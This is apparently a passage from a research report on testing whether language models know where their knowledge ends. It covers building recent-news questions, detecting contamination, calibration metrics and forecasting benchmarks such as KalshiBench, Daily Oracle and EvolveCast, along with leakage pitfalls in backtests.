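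Using the last month above guessing, instead of the last changepoint, accounts for slow declines like that of Claude Opus 4.5. Including the stated cutoff protects against missing knowledge hidden by refusals. The three-month margin is a judgement. It covers the one-quarter shifts in the boundaries for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 when the threshold changed, and the two months by which DeepSeek-V4-Flash's knowledge ran past May 2025. Added to the stated cutoff alone, it would have been too short for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the gap was seven months, so testers still need to measure where a model's knowledge ends. Even with a margin, they need to check each question for leaked answers, for example with a *no-context probe*, in which the tester asks the model the question without documents or tools.

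The amount of usable news this rule leaves varies widely between models. Gemini 3 Pro's stated cutoff is January 2025, which is also the last month in which it scored noticeably above zero. Its usable news therefore starts in May 2025, which left about six months of news when Google released the model in November. Claude Opus 4.5 has a stated cutoff of August 2025, so its usable news starts in December. Anthropic released it in late November, when there was no usable news yet. Starting in February, just after the model's last changepoint, would have added ten months of news, but the model could still answer some of the early questions.

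At LLMLagBench's rate of seven questions a week, a three-month margin removes about 90 finished questions. Replacing them would mean checking around 450 machine-written candidates, since only one in five passed.

For a model whose parameters are public, testers can remove the uncertainty about where its knowledge ends by using only news from after its release, because the downloaded file cannot change. This excludes a lot of news if the developer released the model long after its cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B came out in August 2025, 13 months after its stated cutoff. Using news only from after that release, instead of from November 2024 onward, excludes another nine months of news, or about 270 questions.

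Comparing several models on the same questions excludes even more news. The measured cutoffs in Jia's audit span 22 months, so questions that are new to every model would leave out almost two years of news that could have been used to test the model with the earliest cutoff. Jia prefers to set a separate window for each model. That preserves more news, but the models then answer different questions, and a difference in their scores may come from the questions.

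## Writing questions from recent news

Once testers know which dates are safe for a model, they can turn news from after those dates into questions. They need new questions, because updating the answers to old ones is not enough. RealTime QA (2023) regularly released new questions, but they came from quizzes on news sites, which supplied only about ten per release. FreshQA (2024) keeps the same 600 questions while its maintainers update the answers, many of which change slowly and predictably. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) tested models on FreshQA without internet access. The models still answered 55% to 74% of all the questions correctly, and 34% to 47% of the 154 with fast-changing answers. The same models scored only 10% to 21.5% on questions the researchers wrote from news of November and December 2025.

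Zhang and colleagues wanted to test how well models search the web, so some of their choices don't suit a test of confidence. But they documented their procedure in detail, and most of it can be reused here.

### From article to question

The first step is to sample articles from many days, topics and regions. Otherwise, one dominant story can supply a large share of the questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) uses a quota of 25 questions per region per day, all from BBC articles published that day. Without quotas, places that get more coverage supply more of the questions. For *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) collected the news reports cited in Wikipedia's yearly summaries of events in 22 countries and worldwide, then had a language model write questions from those reports. This produced 4,242 English questions about the United Kingdom and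 59 about Papua New Guinea.

Regions also matter because models are less accurate about some than others. For 12 of the 22 countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States, and the largest gap was 41 points. If a test's recent questions come mostly from poorly covered countries and its older ones mostly from the United States, low confidence on the recent questions may be due to the country rather than to the event being missing from the training data.

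The tester then groups reports of the same event, which prevents one story from yielding several near-identical questions and provides a second source for checking the answer. Zhang and colleagues took events from Wikipedia's current-events pages and searched about 100 news outlets for reports published between 3 days before and 11 days after each event. After they removed unrelated articles, an average of 5.3 reports per event remained. They worked from archived copies, which guards against later edits that publishers often make without changing a page's date. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used fixed monthly snapshots of news sites for the same reason when they turned news into training questions for a forecasting model in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*.

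The tester extracts one fact from each group and restates it so that it makes sense without the article. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), for example, reduces each article to a single sentence with full names, a date if needed and a short explanation of anything unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues instead required each question to combine facts from several articles, which makes the questions a harder test of web search. In a test of confidence, such questions would make errors ambiguous, because the model might know every fact and still combine them wrongly.

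Each question should ask about a completed event, give its date and have one short answer. Almeida and colleagues told their question-writing model to use the past tense, avoid changing facts such as death tolls, and never refer to the article. Such rules matter because stored answers expire. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) lists several expired answers in popular datasets, including "Beijing" as the city that will host the next Winter Olympics. The researchers corrected this to Milan, but that answer also expired after the Games of February 2026. They also trained a small classifier to flag questions whose answers may change. It scored 0.906 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.637, so it can help with a first pass over a large set.

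Open questions are safer than yes-or-no questions. Journalists mostly report things that happened, so the wording of a yes-or-no question generated from news can give away the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of one set of such questions. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with short, non-numeric answers, usually names or places.

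A question can also contain its own answer. Chandak and colleagues told their generator not to reveal the answer, yet more than 40% of the questions they selected contained it exactly, often in the background notes. A second model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a plain text search found the rest. Of roughly 745,000 candidate questions, 7% passed all the filters.

### Checking the answer and the dates

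Zhang and colleagues checked each answer by giving the question and its articles back to GPT-5.1, which had written the question, and kept the question only if the model reached the same answer. This catches careless misreadings, but not errors in the reporting or mistakes the model makes twice. A human reviewer then rejected about 15% of the questions that had passed every automated check. A second reviewer, from outside the project, rejected 19% of a sample of 100 questions and agreed with the first reviewer on 92% of the sample.

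A source outside the original group of articles is a stronger check. Chandak and colleagues gave the questions for their final test set to another model with web search and kept the 85% it answered correctly. For an official decision, the best second source is usually the record of the body that made the decision.

The tester should record the date of the event separately from the date of the article, because news outlets often report things late or mention old facts in passing. Chandak and colleagues searched for the earliest date on which each answer was available and required it to be after May 2025. Only 64% of the questions passed, although all of the articles had seemed recent enough. A test of ignorance should use the day the fact first became public, which may be earlier than either the article or the event it covers.

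### One article, four questions

In one example, Chandak and colleagues used the *Guardian*'s live blog on Ukraine of 17 July 2025 to write a forecasting question asking who would be confirmed as the country's new prime minister by that date. To test whether a model already has the fact, a tester can restate it as a sentence: "On 17 July 2025, Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, confirmed Yulia Svyrydenko as prime minister." The table shows one good question and three faulty ones written from this sentence.

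| Question | Stored answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Whom did Ukraine's parliament confirm as prime minister on 17 July 2025? | Yulia Svyrydenko | Usable |
| Which body voted to confirm Ukraine's new prime minister on 17 July 2025? | The Verkhovna Rada | Predictable from earlier knowledge |
| According to the article, who is the new prime minister? | Yulia Svyrydenko | Depends on a text the model cannot see |
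| Who is the prime minister of Ukraine? | Depends on the day | Answer changes |

The second question includes a recent date, but a model can answer it from older knowledge because parliament has confirmed Ukraine's prime ministers for decades. The model would be right to answer confidently, and the tester would wrongly record the answer as knowledge of an event after the cutoff.

The third question doesn't name a country or a date. A model might reasonably give low confidence because it can't tell which prime minister the question is about, and that wouldn't show whether it knows who the prime minister is. Zhang and colleagues instruct their generator to avoid several versions of this mistake, including "according to the CNN article" and "one report said X, another report said Y".

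An answer stored on 16 July for the fourth question would have been wrong the next day. The question is also unfair to a model whose knowledge ends earlier, because it doesn't indicate that the answer may have changed. Such a model may confidently name the previous prime minister, and the tester can't tell whether it lacks the news or is answering for an earlier date.

For the usable question, the event and the article are both dated 17 July 2025. The second source is parliament's record of the appointment. The tester should save a copy of the live blog page, since it changes throughout the day.

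Under the three-month margin, the question is recent enough for Gemini 3 Pro, whose usable news starts in May 2025, but not for Claude Opus 4.5, whose usable news starts in December. A model could also guess the answer. Parliament had scheduled the vote, so earlier reports may have named likely candidates, and a well-informed model could name a senior minister. A confidence of 10% or 20% in that guess would be sensible.

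### How a model can know or guess later news

Some facts about an event become public long before it happens. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) asked models when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered 14 October 2025, despite a stated cutoff of June 2024, because Microsoft had announced the date years in advance.

Other events can be anticipated from earlier news. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met that year, and it replied that it knew of no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly gave 15 November. The model may have been trained on some later data, or it may have worked out the likely date, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. *WorldReasoner* (2026) handles such cases by excluding, for each model, any question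 that was already open before that model's cutoff, even if the answer came later.

New articles also repeat old facts. One of Lai and Huang's questions is based on an April 2026 event but asks which office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022. Any model with decent coverage of American politics could answer that he was lieutenant governor.

A model can sometimes calculate the answer to a question about recent news from older facts. For example, one question asks how long the Boko Haram insurgency in Borno State had lasted by April 2026. The insurgency began in 2009, so a model that knows that year can subtract it from 2026 to get 17 years.

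Some questions also have few plausible answers. Zhang and colleagues asked which US agency had carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock allegedly used by drug smugglers. Several models correctly answered the CIA without searching. The researchers attribute this to the agency's long history of covert operations abroad.

Updates after pre-training are harder to detect. A stated cutoff may cover only pre-training, while the developer continues to collect examples of users' preferences for months. The system prompt can also contain news. According to Paleka and colleagues, the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app reportedly told a model with a November 2024 cutoff that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025. Testers can avoid this by using the developer's API and writing the system prompt themselves.

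They must also switch off web search, since limiting it by date doesn't work reliably. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to January to September 2024. One result had a listed date of 14 January but mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

### Contamination in a test designed to avoid it

*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often new material depends on old knowledge. It studies automated fact-checking, in which a system searches for evidence and decides whether a claim is true. Developers of fact-checking tests often collect claims published after the models' cutoffs and assume that this prevents contamination. To test this assumption, the researchers collected 901 English claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed between October and December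 2025.

Their method has three steps. A model first writes a fact-checking article about the claim from memory. GPT-4o-mini then extracts the pieces of evidence from that article and from the one written by human fact-checkers. Finally, an algorithm pairs the two lists so as to make the total similarity as high as possible, using each piece at most once. If the human article contains $|E|$ pieces of evidence and $f$ is the similarity of a pair, the claim's score is

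$$s=\frac{1}{|E|}\;\max_{\text{pairings}}\;\sum_{(\tilde e,\,e)} f(\tilde e,e)$$

Here $e$ is a piece of evidence from the human article and $\tilde e$ is one from the model's article. Suppose the fact-checkers used four pieces of evidence and the model's best matches have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The score is then their sum, 2.4, divided by 4, or 0.6.

He and colleagues calculated the score with three measures of similarity, one that compares words and two that compare meaning. They flagged a claim as potentially contaminated only if it passed 0.25 on the measure of words and 0.6 on both measures of meaning. They chose the 0.6 threshold by comparing the scores with human judgements of 180 claims. At that threshold, the two measures of meaning agreed with the human judgements only 76% and 82% of the time, so the shares below are estimates.

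They then ran each model in a fact-checking system with access to web search and compared its accuracy on flagged and unflagged claims.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Claims flagged | Accuracy on flagged claims | Accuracy on other claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Aug 2025 | 17.1% | 61.0% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Oct 2023 | 23.0% | 65.2% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Jan 2025 | 22.9% | 71.4% | 60.9% |
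| Gemini 3 Flash | Jan 2025 | 20.1% | 74.6% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Unknown | 20.3% | 57.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Unknown | 29.3% | 74.6% | 63.7% |

All six models did better on the flagged claims, and the difference in accuracy was statistically significant for four of them. The gap reached 11.34 points for Gemini 3 Flash on macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts (supported, refuted and not enough evidence). Gemini 3 Flash ranked first on the flagged claims, but GPT-5.2 ranked first on the rest.

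Leaked training data probably doesn't explain most of this. GPT-4o-mini's knowledge ended two years before the claims appeared, yet the researchers flagged more claims for it than for GPT-5.2, whose knowledge ended only weeks before. Their examples suggest instead that models could judge some claims from older facts. One claim from December 2025 was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. This had happened in Scarborough in 2022, and the BBC had reported it. Another claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. A model can reject this without recent news because he was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30.

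The gap in accuracy may partly reflect a difference in difficulty, since claims that well-known facts can settle are likely to be easier for any system, with or without contamination. He and colleagues drew both groups of claims from the same sources and months and found them similar in topic and style, but one group could still be harder than the other.

Only 154 of the 901 claims remained after the researchers removed every claim for which any of the six models exceeded the threshold on any measure. Ordinary news questions are probably less affected by this problem, because fact-checkers spend much of their time on old stories that are circulating again. A tester still needs to find out how many questions a model can answer from memory or by guessing.

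### The no-context probe

The usual way to find out is a no-context probe. Lai and Huang used one in FutureBench, a benchmark for studying whether models believe misleading passages. They grouped English questions from TiEBe by period into two *cohorts*. The earlier cohort has 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, and the later one has 1,802 about events from November 2024 to April 2026.

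They told each model to use only its own knowledge and to reply with a fixed phrase if it didn't know the answer. They classified a question as known to a model if the model answered it correctly, and as unknown if the model answered wrongly or abstained. The same question can therefore be known to one model and unknown to another.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Correct, earlier cohort | Correct, later cohort |
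|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Jul 2024 | 41.0% | 1.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Aug 2024 | 52.5% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Oct 2024 | Not tested | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | Sep 2024 | 77.9% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Jun 2024 | 59.8% | 4.8% |
| o4-mini | Jun 2024 | 62.4% | 10.0% |

Classifying questions by date alone would have mislabeled many in the earlier cohort. DeepSeek-V3 failed 59% of that cohort, although all the events happened before its stated cutoff. Dates were much more reliable for the later cohort, but every model still answered some of those questions correctly.

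On the later cohort, o4-mini gave the most correct answers, even though it has one of the earliest cutoffs. GPT-5.1 has a later cutoff and showed more knowledge of the earlier events, but it got fewer than half as many of the later ones right. Later training data therefore probably doesn't explain o4-mini's score. It may have guessed more often where other models abstained, or been better at inferring answers from older facts.

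Some of the later questions may also cover news that was in certain models' training data. The cohort begins in November 2024, the month Anthropic gives as the end of the public data used to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a three-month margin, testers would use news starting from March 2025 for that model and from January 2025 for GPT-5.1.

The probe has two weaknesses. Lai and Huang collected only one answer per question, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge. They also let the model abstain, which can hide knowledge, as GPT-5's denials did in FinDendro. Testers should therefore add a second run that requires an answer.

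A correct answer also isn't enough to tell how the model got it. One check is to put the same question to a model whose knowledge ended well before the event. If that model also answers correctly, the answer can probably be guessed or inferred, and there is no need to suspect a leak. If it fails, the source of the newer model's answer is still unclear, because the newer model may just be better at guessing.

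### Why correct answers must stay in the test

Deleting every question that the tested model gets right without help ruins the result of a confidence test. Developers who build questions for training or testing web search often use this filter, because a question that can be answered without searching can't train or test search. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists such a filter among its quality checks.

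Suppose a model answers 100 recent-news questions. It has 5% confidence in 80 of its answers, and 4 of those are correct. It has 30% confidence in the other 20, and 6 of those are correct. Its confidence matches its accuracy at both levels. The tester then deletes the 10 questions the model got right, assuming it must have known the answers.

| Measure | All 100 questions | The 90 left after deletion |
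|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10% | 0% |
| Mean confidence | 10% | 8.9% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.089 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | Undefined |
| Brier score | 0.080 | 0.016 |
| Brier skill score | 0.11 | Undefined |

The model hasn't changed, but it now appears overconfident. Removing every correct answer makes accuracy zero, as in a test made up entirely of unanswerable questions, so any confidence looks excessive. Yet the Brier score improves fivefold, because the deleted answers were the ones on which the model's low confidence had produced the largest errors.

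The same error can occur without deleting anything. If a tester sorts questions into known and unknown by whether the model answered correctly, and then calculates calibration for the unknown group alone, accuracy in that group is again zero by construction. Using a separate run of the model for the sorting weakens the effect but doesn't remove it, because a model that failed a question once will probably fail it again. Lai and Huang's groups suit their purpose of seeing how a misleading passage changes an answer, but for calibration the tester should use the whole cohort.

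Deleting questions that a different model got right is less damaging, but it still removes the easier questions, which the tested model is also more likely to get right. That lowers the tested model's accuracy on the remaining questions and can make sensible confidence look too high.

The remedy is to remove questions only for faults that a reviewer can identify without seeing the tested model's answers, such as a wrong answer key, ambiguous wording or a report from before the cutoff. If a surprising correct answer leads the tester to look for earlier reports, the tester should do the same search for a random sample of the questions the model got wrong. Otherwise the tester will find faults mainly among the questions the model got right, and deleting those would bring the error back.

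### Refreshing the test

A set of recent questions goes out of date quickly, because developers keep training models on later news. Claude Opus 4.5 has a stated cutoff of August 2025, so roughly half of the period covered by FutureBench's later cohort is no longer new to it. Zhang and colleagues plan to replace their questions every quarter. They put the latest two months of news in the test set and the month before in a validation set, and use older news for training. Their first release had more than 1,100 questions and cost about $700 to build, so frequent updates are affordable, but a person still has to check the final test set.

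Lai and Huang recommend keeping the old cohorts unchanged and adding new ones beside them. Researchers can then use the old cohorts to compare a newer model's answers with earlier models' answers to the same questions, and the new ones to test how it handles more recent events. The results should be kept separate because the cohorts differ in topics and difficulty as well as dates.

Suppose a developer updates a model, and its accuracy on the 2025 cohort rises from 5% to 45%. On a new 2026 cohort of the same size, it scores 5%, so its pooled accuracy is 25%. If the updated model states 25% confidence on every question, it will look perfectly calibrated on the pooled questions, even though it is underconfident by 20 points on the 2025 cohort and overconfident by 20 points on the 2026 cohort.

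To allow later comparisons, the tester needs to keep the questions, event dates, answer keys, prompts, model responses and marks, and record the exact version of each model. Lai and Huang accessed their models through an outside service and did not record the exact versions, so they cannot rule out that a provider changed a model between runs.

If testers publish an old cohort, its questions and answers may enter the training data of later models, which could then recall the test without having learned about the events from the news. Testers can check for this by writing a second question about each event and keeping it private. If a model answers the public questions confidently and correctly but fails many of the private ones, it has probably memorised the test.

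## Asking for forecasts instead of facts

Testers can instead ask about outcomes that are still undecided when they write the question. For example, a week before Ukraine's parliament voted on a new prime minister in July 2025, they could have asked whom it would choose, and nobody could have looked up the answer.

The right response is therefore a probability, whereas a model should abstain on a past event it never read about.

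Factual questions and forecasts also reveal different forms of overconfidence. A model that confidently names the winner of an election missing from its training data is treating a guess as a memory. If it instead gives 95% to outcomes that happen 70% of the time, it overestimates how predictable the world is, though it may still correctly identify its answers as guesses. A good score on forecasts is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell memory from invention.

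An outcome that is open when a question is written may be settled by the time a model answers it, so testers should tell the model what date to forecast from. Without that date, the model may be right to abstain.

### KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduces KalshiBench, a test of 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people trade contracts on future events. The questions resolved in October and November 2025. Each contract has written settlement rules, so every question has a definite answer to grade against. The paper shares its main title with the 2023 study by Yin and colleagues.

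Five models received each question and its rules, without web search. They answered "yes" or "no" and gave a number from 0 to 100 for the probability of "yes". The last two columns of the table below come from Nel's detailed results.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence in its answer | ECE | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.120 | 191 | 177 |
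| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 0.298 | 211 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 0.297 | 228 | 117 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 65.3% | 80.1% | 0.395 | 231 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 0.284 | 204 | 42 |

Nel concluded that all five models were overconfident and that extended reasoning made calibration worse. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had a positive Brier skill score (0.057), meaning that its forecasts scored better than a constant forecast of 40%, the share of questions that resolved "yes".

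Much of the measured error probably comes from a misunderstanding about what the number meant. Nel scored it as the probability of "yes", so each of GPT-5.2's 231 "no" answers should have come with a number below 50. Only one number in the whole test was that low. The model evidently gave its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, so a confident and correct "no" counted as a large error. The averages support this explanation. GPT-5.2's numbers averaged about 79.8, and 40.3% of the questions resolved "yes", a difference of 39.5 points, which matches its ECE of 0.395.

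The average confidence in the table avoids the problem because it depends only on a number's distance from 50. A "no" with the number 10 and a "no" with the number 90 both count as 90% confidence. On this measure, GPT-5.2 was overconfident by 14.8 points, Claude Opus 4.5 by 4.5 points, and Qwen3-235B by 16 points, the largest gap of the five models. The models were still overconfident on average, but the ECE figures exaggerate how overconfident most of them were.

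The same misunderstanding distorts the skill scores, so KalshiBench does not show that four of the models forecast worse than the base rate would have. It also does not show that reasoning hurts calibration, because Nel did not run GPT-5.2 at a lower reasoning setting.

### What else could explain the error

With 300 questions, chance can move a model's accuracy by about five percentage points in either direction. That is as large as the spread between the five models and larger than Claude Opus 4.5's average overconfidence. Chance also inflates the ECE, because random gaps in the bins add up instead of cancelling out. A perfectly calibrated model that gave the same confidence levels as Claude Opus 4.5 would still score about 0.06 on average, half of what Nel measured.

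These estimates assume the questions are independent. Nel kept at most two from each recurring series, but all 300 resolved within 46 days, and one event can settle several markets. If the questions came in pairs that always resolved the same way, the five-point margin would grow to more than seven points.

Correlation between outcomes can also reward overconfidence, as Paleka and colleagues show with an example. Suppose a hidden event, such as an election result, has an equal chance of making every outcome in a test two-thirds likely or one-third likely. A forecaster who cannot foresee the event should state 50% throughout. But one who states 67% throughout will usually score better if the event makes the outcomes two-thirds likely, which happens half the time. The remedy is to repeat the test from several starting dates, so that the same hidden event does not decide every round.

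Base rates make the accuracy figures look better than they are. Always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time, and the models beat that by only four to ten percentage points. "Unchanged" was a similarly safe answer to FinDendro's interest-rate questions.

Market selection probably works in the opposite direction. Traders have little reason to bet on an outcome that is nearly certain, so markets tend to leave out easy questions that justify high confidence. Sports made up 28% of the sample and politics 18%. A model that is overconfident about these subjects may be well calibrated on the questions its users ask.

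Leaked answers cast less doubt on the finding of overconfidence, because they would normally make confident answers more accurate. But Nel lists October 2025 as the cutoff for both GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so the test leaves no safety margin for either model.

KalshiBench is fair evidence that these models were too sure of their forecasts, but weak evidence about whether they know what they do not know. The errors could come from poor judgement about sports or politics as easily as from a failure to notice missing facts.

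### Results from 2026

There appear to be no published KalshiBench results for the leading models of late 2026, but similar tests cover models released after Nel's study. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, and gave them only the question. On the later half of the questions, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. Always forecasting the share of "yes" outcomes would have scored about 0.216. The models' skill scores were therefore 0.11 to 0.15, a modest but clear improvement on the base rate.

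The researchers counted every question resolved on or after 30 June 2025 as "post-cutoff" for every model. That date is three months after Claude Opus 4.1's cutoff, but the listed cutoffs of the other three Claude models run from July 2025 to January 2026. Some of their "post-cutoff" questions may therefore concern events covered in their training data. Claude Opus 4.1 still had the best score, although it was the only one of the four without this possible advantage.

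Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, tested models that could search a fixed collection of web pages. They split the Brier score into parts, which shows whether a forecaster is well calibrated or merely cautious. If the forecasts fall into groups, with $n_k$ forecasts in group $k$, the usual split is

$$\text{BS}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{refinement}}+\bar y(1-\bar y)$$

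Here $\bar p_k$ is the mean forecast in the group, $\bar y_k$ is the share of its questions that resolved "yes", and $\bar y$ is the same share for the whole test. Refinement is high when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. The last term depends only on the questions.

| Agent | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
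| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

Taking the square roots of these calibration errors gives typical gaps of 5 to 11 percentage points between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. Grok had the best calibration but the worst accuracy. Paleka and colleagues show how this can happen with the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. One who gives five favourites 10% each, including the eventual winner, and everyone else 0.5% is less well calibrated, but the forecast is far more useful. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, calibration and a logarithmic score together.

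Forecasting accuracy has risen quickly since KalshiBench. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The comparison extrapolates from human forecasts collected in 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, down from about 20 points a year earlier. The 0.26-point difference was not statistically significant. Many of these systems combine several models with web search, so their scores are weak evidence of whether any single model knows the limits of its own memory.

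*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four leading agents made similar predictions for the tournament's 104 matches but differed sharply in calibration. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reported that training a small open model on forecasting questions reduced its calibration error from 0.170 to 0.103 in a version without search or market prices.

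Asking a model to forecast its own success comes closer to testing self-knowledge. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's stated chances of solving 87 open conjectures in geometry with its results. The model gave itself an average chance of 61.7% but solved only nine (10.3%). Its forecasts still distinguished somewhat between the conjectures it solved and those it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.714.

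### Daily Oracle and the gradual decline

Market questions are limited to what traders find interesting. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, instead had models write forecasting questions from each day's news. Their test, Daily Oracle, takes six articles a day from US outlets such as CNN and NPR, three at random and three on prominent topics. It then works in four steps:

1. A model summarises the article and discards it if it reports no new event.
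2. A stronger model writes two yes-or-no questions, one with each answer, and two multiple-choice questions with their correct answers.
3. The stronger model adds three wrong options to each multiple-choice question.
4. A model scores each question from 0 to 2 on seven criteria, such as whether anyone could have answered it before publication. Questions need at least 13 of the 14 points.

The researchers produced 31,510 questions about events from 2020 to 2024. In a check of 60 questions, the model's decision to accept or reject each one matched the consensus of four people 85% of the time.

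The tested models answered from memory. Over the five years, their average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on yes-or-no questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for four of the eight models.

| Model | Stated cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Apr 2024 | 76.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |
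| GPT-4 | Apr 2023 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Mar 2023 | 52.4% | 54.2% | 50.7% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Sep 2021 | 50.3% | 50.4% | 44.4% | 41.5% | 43.1% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell eight points between 2021 and 2023, all before its stated cutoff. Three years after its own cutoff, GPT-3.5 still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. A question about an event just after the cutoff therefore differs from one about an event two years later, because the model can still extrapolate from what it last read. Testers should record the time between the cutoff and each event, and report confidence and accuracy for each period instead of pooling all questions from after the cutoff.

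Some of the smoothness comes from the five-month moving averages that Dai and colleagues plotted, which spread a sudden drop over several months. A model can also often pick the right answer from four options without having read the news. Open questions about specific facts are harder to guess, which may be why Grok 4's score on them fell so sharply within weeks.

Refusals also account for some of the decline, because the researchers marked them as wrong. Mixtral-8x7B's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 57.8% to 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A test of confidence should count refusals separately, since the model may have been right not to answer.

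Most models were less accurate on later questions, even when they could read the article containing the answer. Dai and colleagues attribute this to outdated internal representations, but the later questions may also be harder or less clear.

### Whether confidence moves with the news

A model can get a single forecast right by luck. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) tests whether a model's confidence changes sensibly when new information arrives. The test, EvolveCast, uses 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, where people revise their forecasts over time. The researchers treated each new comment on a question as a sign of news and searched the previous week's articles for the one that best matched the comment. This gave 1,613 question-article pairs.

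Each model made one forecast without the article and another after seeing the article's headline. The researchers compared the change with the change in the human crowd's forecast, not with the final outcome. If the evidence supports 60%, forecasting 100% is a mistake even if the event later happens.

The best model's forecast moved the same way as the crowd's (up, down or no change) in only 35% of cases. On average, every model's forecasts were further from the crowd's after it saw the news than before. The two larger reasoning models did worse when they were also given all the earlier news.

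The models understood the news better than they could turn it into a probability. When the researchers asked directly whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, an 8-billion-parameter model matched the crowd 49% of the time, up from 34% when it gave probabilities.

Yuan and colleagues describe the updates as inconsistent or too cautious, but their scales make the size of the changes hard to judge. The models rated likelihood from 1 to 10, so they could not express a change of five percentage points. The researchers also transformed the crowd's forecasts, but not the models' ratings, with a formula that turns 100% into about 73%. The results on the direction of the changes are more reliable, but they cover only models with up to 8 billion parameters and may not hold for much larger ones.

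### How answers leak into a backtest

The safest way to test forecasts is to collect them before the outcome and wait. Because this can take months, researchers often use a *backtest*, in which a model forecasts as if from a past date, so the tester can score it immediately. But information from after that date can reach the model in several ways.

An old article may contain later edits or a sidebar with current headlines. Some testers filter out pages that obviously reveal the outcome, but Paleka and colleagues point out that this introduces another bias. If a publisher later corrects an article that originally pointed to the wrong outcome, the filter removes it. That article may have misled forecasters at the time, so removing it makes the backtest easier than the original task. Saved copies avoid this. Liptay and colleagues gave their agents a frozen collection of about 16 million pages,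 roughly 10,000 for each question.

Even low leakage rates matter when an agent reads many pages. *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say* reports that the developers of one system measured leakage in 1.65% of search results. If leaks occur independently, an agent that reads 20 results has a 28% chance of seeing at least one leak.

Search rankings can reveal later events even if every page predates them. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic. Later events had evidently influenced how the search engine ranked old pages. To avoid this, testers can use a simple word-matching search or a ranking model trained before the forecast date.

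A question's inclusion in a test can also give away its answer. Suppose a 2025 backtest includes a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 because the question has been settled. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could only have been settled as "no". Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of Halawi and colleagues' dataset and at least 10% of Tao and colleagues' dataset. Testers can avoid it by keeping only questions for which they could have confirmed any possible answer by the test date.

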